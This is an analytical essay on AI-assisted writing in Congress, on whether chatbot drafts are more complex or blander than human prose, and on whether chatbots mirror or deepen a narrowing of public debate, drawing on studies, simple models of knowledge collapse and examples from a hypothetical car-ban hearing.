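For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the AI-text detector Pangram on the Congressional Record and on bills from the two most recent Congresses. It classified about 3% of floor speeches as largely AI-written, and roughly twice as many as at least partly AI-written. The figure was 26% for "extensions of remarks", which members add to the record without delivering them, often to congratulate a constituent or honour a retirement. So a large part of the AI text in the Congressional Record is ceremonial and was never part of a debate.

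Decker found that the AI-written speeches were wordier, tended to use "we" rather than "I", and referred less often to particular bills or other specifics. In both parties, they were also more socially progressive than other speeches, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. That result needs caution because Decker had Claude score the ideology, and members may use AI for different subjects than they write about themselves. The substantive bills showed no clear change in ideology, and members who used AI did not introduce more of them once Decker adjusted for their earlier productivity.

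According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, congressional staff, who do most of the writing, use chatbots for speeches, press releases, hearing questions and amendments. The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, and about half are in use. One aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a summary into the record of a defence bill with the words "Claude responded" still in it. House guidance forbids staff from letting AI finalise legislation or giving it constituents' private information, but nobody the reporters asked knew of anyone the House or Senate had punished for breaking the rules.

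Some offices set stricter limits. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff may use AI to speed up their work but not to produce finished speeches. Others are giving AI a larger role, and one aide described plans to feed a chatbot a member's past statements so it can write in that member's voice. This could preserve some differences between politicians that a standard prompt would erase.

The House's version of Copilot refuses to criticise parties or politicians. An aide who relies on it to write a speech may therefore get a milder one than the member would have given, unless someone adds the criticism by hand. Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026) reports that specialists who draft bills are complaining about the mess created by chatbot text from staff and advocacy groups.

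Members of Congress used speechwriters long before chatbots existed, so the fair comparison for an AI draft is the draft a staff member would have written, which may itself have consisted of talking points.

### Whether AI drafts are simpler

If chatbots are making political language simpler, the texts they help to write should get lower readability grades than the texts they replace. No published study appears to have tested this on politicians' actual AI-assisted speeches. The nearest evidence comes from texts that researchers generated themselves, and it suggests that chatbots make political language more complex.

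Savoy had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o write State of the Union addresses in the style of six presidents, and included the real address for that year in the prompt. The last column of this table gives Coleman–Liau scores calculated from Savoy's averages.

| | Letters per word | Words per sentence | Words of six or more letters | Approximate grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six presidents | 4.44 | 19.5 | 28.7% | 8.8 |
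| GPT-4o | 4.85 | 20.0 | 37.8% | 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.07 | 21.6 | 40.1% | 12.6 |

The AI speeches score two to four grade levels higher than the presidents' own, mostly because they use longer words. They were also about a tenth as long, so they had less room for the stories and examples that bring in everyday vocabulary. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are both old models, and GPT-4o's speeches were closer to the presidents' than GPT-3.5's, so current models might be closer still.

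Suvanto and colleagues' training texts allow a second comparison, with newer models. They did not study readability, but they report the average number of characters and words in each set. In English, the human statements have about 6.1 characters per word and both models' versions about 6.6. In Swedish, the figures are 6.6 for the human statements and 7.2 for Gemini's versions. If sentence length stays the same, the English difference adds more than two and a half grades on the Coleman–Liau index. Some of the difference may arise because the summaries left out details such as dates and figures, which count as short words.

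Results from related kinds of writing are mixed. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) associates AI use with longer words and more complex syntax. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) finds that articles rewritten by AI tend to be less readable on six measures. But *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) suggests that AI may have simplified the vocabulary of reviews at one conference.

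Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by comparing the LIX readability scores of Swedish politicians' motions before and after they started using AI, with colleagues on the same committees who did not use it as a control group. They would also need to check what the motions argue and what evidence they cite. If AI drafts are wordier and less specific, as Decker found in Congress, a readability formula could rate them as more sophisticated than the speeches they replaced.

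## Do chatbots mirror or deepen a decline in public debate?

Critics who think chatbots harm public debate make an argument with five claims, which starts with the prose that models learn from and ends with the arguments the public hears. One can accept some of the claims and reject others, and a readability formula can't settle whether the harm is real.

| Claim | What it makes of chatbots | What would test it |
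|---|---|---|
| Public prose was already formulaic, and models reproduce it | A mirror | Comparing model text with similar human text from before 2022 |
| Training for broad approval smooths it further | A cause of blander text, though not yet of blander debate | Comparing one model before and after each training stage |
| People adopt the result | A cause | Giving chatbots to some people at random |
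| It returns as training data and as a norm of good style | An amplifier | Tracking successive models, and the style of people who don't use them |
| Debate loses positions and distinctions it needs | A cause of harm | Counting the positions and reasons in real debates over time |

If chatbots only mirror the decline, getting rid of them would not improve debate. Evidence-based language in Congress began to decline in the 1970s, decades before chat models, so that trend fits the mirror claim but can't support the other claims.

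### Prose that was already formulaic

Chayka calls AI "a technology of averages" whose answers tend towards consensus in prose and ideas. Rudko and co-authors make the same complaint in the title of their article, "ChatGPT is incredible (at being average)". The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak*, warns that people who chase "ChatGPT level polish" end up with the "LinkedIn average", the bland corporate language common on that site. Bender means this as a criticism of chatbots, but her comparison also supports the claim that they mirror an existing decline, since LinkedIn was full of such prose before ChatGPT existed.

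In Programmable Mutter's *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*, the political scientist Henry Farrell recalls a Gene Wolfe novel featuring a prisoner of war from a country whose citizens may speak only in approved slogans. The prisoner tells a story made entirely of these slogans, and the narrator realises how much ordinary speech also "consists of set locutions". Language models depend on this predictability. But listeners could take the prisoner's story as praise of the regime or as an attack on it, so stock phrases don't prevent a person from saying something new.

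However, the prose that chat models learn from can't fully explain their narrowness, because base models learn from the same clichés and still give varied answers. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a 2026 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, argues that models reflect dominant patterns and that training then amplifies them by favouring whatever is frequent and smoothing over the rest.

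Much of the public argument is about whether AI can write anything good. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in The New Yorker that art comes from making many choices, and that someone who types a short prompt leaves most of them to the software. Farrell thinks the danger to culture doesn't depend on who is right about this, because a technology could produce decent individual works and still make a culture less varied. Farrell's example is a model trained on the games of moderately skilled chess players. At a low temperature, it played better than they did because it avoided their individual mistakes and chose the moves that most of them would recognise as good. This works in chess, but a culture also needs odd choices, because a few of them turn out to be valuable. If Farrell is right, neither readers' high ratings for AI stories nor a bad AI poem is evidence about whether AI makes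 culture less varied.

### Whose average it is

Chayka points out that OpenAI can win more subscribers if more people find its models' output acceptable, which gives it a financial reason to "shave the edges off" people's attitudes and styles. The novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara adds that a company gets economies of scale "if everything is the same".

The training evidence supports only part of this. Preference tuning can favour the answer that offends fewest people, but OLMo 3's stories lost most of their variety earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3 comes from a non-profit institute, so a model can lose variety even when its developer doesn't need subscribers. The commercial motive could still affect it indirectly, since its developers trained it on many example answers from companies' models.

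Vara mainly argues that average text isn't neutral. Vara told Chayka that its mediocrity gives it "an illusion of safety" while it reinforces "cultural hegemony", in which one group's outlook is so dominant that it passes for common sense. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani similarly argue in Trends in Cognitive Sciences that models drift towards the norms of English-speaking, wealthy and well-educated people, and that this creates an illusion of consensus.

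To test this, researchers need to know whose views and style the model's average resembles, which a measure of variety alone doesn't show. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani cite work in which GPT-3.5 answered questionnaires about values 1,000 times. Its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures and were closest to those from rich Western societies. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but the co-writing experiment with Indian and American participants points the same way, since the Indian essays moved further towards the American ones than the American essays moved towards the Indian ones. There is therefore some evidence for Vara's claim on culture and style. It is less clear that the same group's opinions dominate on political questions, where developers tell their models to stay balanced.

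### How firmly people hold on to their own ideas

Experiments already show that people adopt some of what a model offers. In a 2024 experiment from Santa Clara University, which Chayka describes, fewer than 100 people had to suggest, for example, how to make a stuffed toy more fun to play with. Some used ChatGPT, and others used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cryptic prompts that the musician Brian Eno and the painter Peter Schmidt published in 1975. The ChatGPT users' ideas were more alike. Since both groups had help, the convergence came from the kind of help they got. Max Kreminski, who worked on the analysis, says that people start with a range of their own ideas and gradually slip into a "curationist mode", in which they choose among the model's ideas.

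Two works on how cultures change, neither of them about AI, suggest that a culture may not simply absorb whatever a chatbot says most often. In *Cultural evolution and cultural attraction* (2025), Alberto Acerbi argues that people don't copy ideas faithfully but rebuild them each time, and that their psychology and circumstances change the result in systematic ways. In *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture* (2025), Acerbi and De Courson use mathematical models to show that even weak personal preferences, acting alongside social influence, can determine where a culture settles.

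A small example shows how far this reassurance goes. Let x be the share of people who use a certain phrase. In each period, a fraction a of people choose by their own taste, which favours the phrase with probability p. A fraction b copy a chatbot, which uses the phrase with probability c, and everyone else copies another person at random. Then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-a-b)\,x_t + a\,p + b\,c$$

Without a chatbot, b is zero and x settles at p, even if a is tiny and the phrase began as a craze. With a chatbot, x settles at (ap + bc)/(a + b). Suppose 20% of people would choose the phrase by taste and the chatbot always uses it. If a and b are both 5%, the phrase settles at 60%. If the chatbot then drops the phrase, its use drifts back to 20%.

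Personal taste can therefore undo a temporary influence but only limit a permanent one. The rise and fall of "delve" in podcasts fits this pattern. A chatbot that presented the same argument for years would be a harder test, particularly if it also changed people's tastes. Tastes are fixed in the model, but the experiments with slanted writing assistants suggest that attitudes can change.

Adopting a model's style can also benefit people. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani accept that a shared standard language can reduce prejudice against people who speak non-standard dialects, and that too much diversity makes it harder to communicate and coordinate. In the experiment with story ideas, the least creative writers gained the most. Someone writing in a second language may be heard at a council meeting only because a chatbot tidied up their letter.

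This reply is strong on style. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), which models writers who adapt to a shared assistant, notes that each writer may become easier to understand while the population's language becomes less varied. That trade-off could help debate if it brings in people with new things to say, but would harm it if the letters were fluent and all made the model's points. Telling which has happened requires reading the letters for their content.

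The same paper examines when a personalised assistant would preserve the differences between writers. The social scientist Sandra Matz finds that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences", according to CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*. With personalisation, two people with different tastes could therefore stay different from each other but each encounter fewer surprises.

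### When the output becomes training data

The idea of *knowledge collapse*, which Peterson introduced in 2024, links these effects in a loop. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's definition of it as a "progressive narrowing over time", and *Doom Researching* (2026) describes the steps. Models produce text from the most typical part of what they learned. People who rely on them mostly encounter these typical ideas, and their own writing reflects them. Developers train the next models on this writing, and the range of ideas narrows again. Knowledge collapse differs from model collapse, which is the degradation of the models themselves, in that it concerns the ideas people still use, so a rare idea can fall out of use even if libraries still hold it.

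Whether the loop leads to collapse depends on its assumptions, which a simple calculation can make visible. Let v be the variety of newly published text, with 1 as the level before chatbots, and let s be the share that AI writes. Assume that a chat model keeps a fraction k of the variety in its training text, that developers train each new model only on the latest round of text, and that AI and human texts share the same average. If h is the variety of the text people write without AI, then

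$$v_{t+1} = (1-s)\,h_t + s\,k\,v_t$$

The table sets k at 0.4, close to what OLMo 3 kept on stories. In the first two columns of results, people who write without AI keep all their variety, so h stays at 1. In the last column, their writing is only as varied as what they read, so h equals v.

| AI's share of new text | Models train only on old human text | Models train on new text | Models train on new text and unaided writers narrow too, after ten rounds |
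|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85% | 83% | 20% |
| 50% | 70% | 63% | 3% |
| 90% | 46% | 16% | under 0.1% |

Feeding AI text back into training makes almost no difference when AI writes 25% of the text, and becomes important only when AI writes most of it. The variety among unaided writers matters far more, because as long as they keep it, v can never fall below their share of the text. The calculation is crude, and developers who keep older text in the training mix would slow the narrowing in every case. But it suggests that critics should worry less about training data and more about whether people keep thinking and writing independently.

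The real share may be near the figure in the first row. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined more than 5 million pages and estimated, after correcting for detection errors, that nearly 25% contained AI-generated text by August 2026. Pew's lower estimate counted only pages that AI had written or substantially edited. AI text was most common on the pages least central to the web's network of links and least common on the most central ones. A developer who favours well-connected pages would therefore collect less AI text.

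AI detection misses part of the feedback loop. *RAG Collapse* gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them unaided. A detector would correctly label the article as human, even though ChatGPT chose the films. Writers who relied on Google's top results created a similar loop, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

Repeated use alone can also narrow content. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems repeatedly turned images into text and the text back into images. The images drifted towards bland stock scenes, even though the systems were not retrained. Few people use AI this way on purpose, but a report goes through something similar when one chatbot drafts it, another summarises it and a third turns it into a speech.

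### When people stop finding things out

In a different model, by Acemoglu and colleagues, knowledge can collapse even if AI output isn't bland. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who works through a difficult case, learning about that patient and adding a little to what all doctors know. The doctor does all the work but gets only the private benefit. An accurate AI recommendation supplies that benefit directly, so the doctor makes less effort and contributes less to common knowledge. The AI draws on the same common knowledge, so its advice eventually gets worse.

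In this model, common knowledge collapses only if the AI is accurate enough to replace people's effort and people sharply reduce that effort when it benefits them less. If professional norms, curiosity or an employer's rules keep people working things out, common knowledge survives. The relevant evidence is therefore how much less people investigate when they have a good chatbot and whether they still publish what they find, not whether their prose becomes less varied.

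*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) combines the two mechanisms, since in its model people copy AI and AI copies AI. It builds on Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of social learning. Copying takes less effort than finding things out, so it spreads. But the more people copy, the more of what they copy is out of date, and the population can end up no better off than without copying. The paper also describes another 2026 model, in which people choose between making an effort and using an AI whose benefit declines with use, and can end up worse off than before AI.

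These arguments describe what could happen under stated conditions. None of them measures a decline in public knowledge, and their conditions differ enough that evidence for one would not confirm the others.

### A norm of good style

People who never use a chatbot may still copy its style if they come to see it as good writing. Morteza Dehghani, who worked on both the long-run study of writing and the Trends in Cognitive Sciences article, told Axios that non-users "start writing more like LLMs" to sound powerful and influential. This would be the most worrying way for the style to spread, because it would remove the variety in unaided writing that protects against collapse. Sourati and colleagues' records of stories, news and abstracts can't confirm that this is happening, because they mix users with non-users. A direct test would follow writers who are known not to use chatbots.

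Some writers are trying to avoid the chatbot style. According to Axios, Alex Mahadevan, who teaches about AI at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, now avoids em dashes and other supposed signs of AI. If enough people do this, the style becomes a mark of low effort and loses its prestige. But Mahadevan's choices still depend on what chatbots do, and removing the dashes from a model's essay doesn't change its argument. Readers may also stop noticing the style. A researcher cited by Design Observer (2026) expects people to get used to simpler AI images and care less about the loss.

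Older technologies standardised language too. The Trends in Cognitive Sciences article traces anxiety about such technologies back to Plato, who worried that writing would weaken memory, and accepts that schools, books and search engines can promote uniformity. It argues that a textbook reader still has to absorb a method and apply it, whereas a chatbot can supply the finished reasoning. Yakura and colleagues add that print repeats the same words to everyone, while a chatbot rebuilds its answer in each conversation, as a storyteller does. This makes convergence harder to see, since no two users have the same text.

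How uniform chatbots seem also depends on which period of mass media they are compared with. American television had three channels in the 1950s and has hundreds now (Quillette, 2026). The last episode of *Seinfeld* drew 76 million viewers in 1998, and that of *The Big Bang Theory* drew 18 million in 2019. Chatbots look like a step towards uniformity compared with the fragmented media of 2019, but the public may still have plenty of variety compared with the 1950s. Some people would welcome more common ground, but similar private answers may not provide it, because viewers of a broadcast know that others saw it and can argue about it the next day.

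### Why views matter more than style

Deliberation works by exposing a proposal to reasons that its supporters had not considered, and most reasons can be understood even in dull prose. At a hearing on the proposed car ban, the council would learn much more from ten residents reading flat, chatbot-polished statements, if one mentioned deliveries, another disabled drivers and a third the cost of buses, than from ten residents with distinctive voices who all talked about air pollution.

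John Stuart Mill thought that people come to know a subject by hearing from "persons of every variety of opinion". Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani quote him and cite Hong and Page's result that groups of people who approach a problem differently outperform groups of the most able individuals. That result applies to problems where everyone can agree which of two solutions is better. It supports variety in how people try to reduce traffic, but it can't show that variety would resolve a dispute about whether clean air matters more than convenience.

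For factual questions, one can calculate what shared sources cost. If n people each make an estimate whose errors average zero, with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two people's errors, then

$$\text{variance of the average} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Suppose 100 residents guess what percentage of shoppers a car ban would drive away, and each is typically wrong by 20 points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by only 2 points. If they consulted similar sources and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 14 points, and adding a million more residents would barely improve it. If they all repeat a chatbot whose estimate is typically wrong by 5 points, they will do worse than the independent group but better than the group that consulted similar sources. Whether a shared chatbot makes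 a group less accurate therefore depends partly on how much its members were already repeating one another.

On value questions, where there is no such error to average away, averaging removes positions and the distinctions within them. For example, a summary that gives one paragraph to each side leaves out the view of a resident who would accept the ban only with exemptions for disabled drivers. The neutral essays on money and happiness show how heavy chatbot use might cause this loss at scale, though they don't establish that the writers held firmer views beforehand.

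Models can also affect which topics people debate. *Narrowing the Horizon* applies agenda-setting theory, which holds that the topics people hear about most become the ones they consider important. If a few models become the main route to information, a few companies gain some of the power that broadcasters once had. *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns of a related effect in fiction, where standard American plots could displace stories such as *Cardamom Town*, whose robbers reform instead of coming to a bad end. People who know only the usual plot may find it harder to imagine rehabilitation as a policy.

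Style still has some value for debate. Listeners can learn from a dialect or an awkward phrase who is affected by a decision, and from hesitation that a speaker might be open to persuasion. Polishing easily removes these cues. But a loss of style is a poor measure of a loss of views, and the studies of public language since ChatGPT have mostly measured style. To show that chatbots are narrowing debate, researchers would need to sort texts such as public submissions on planning decisions by position and reason, then check whether the number of different reasons falls fastest where people use chatbots most.

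Such a study might find an increase. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI pulls people towards the average when they defer to its answers, but can also help them combine ideas from separate fields. A resident who asks for a letter supporting the ban will probably get the usual reasons, but one who asks how other cities treated night-shift workers, or for the best argument against the ban, may bring the council something it had not heard.
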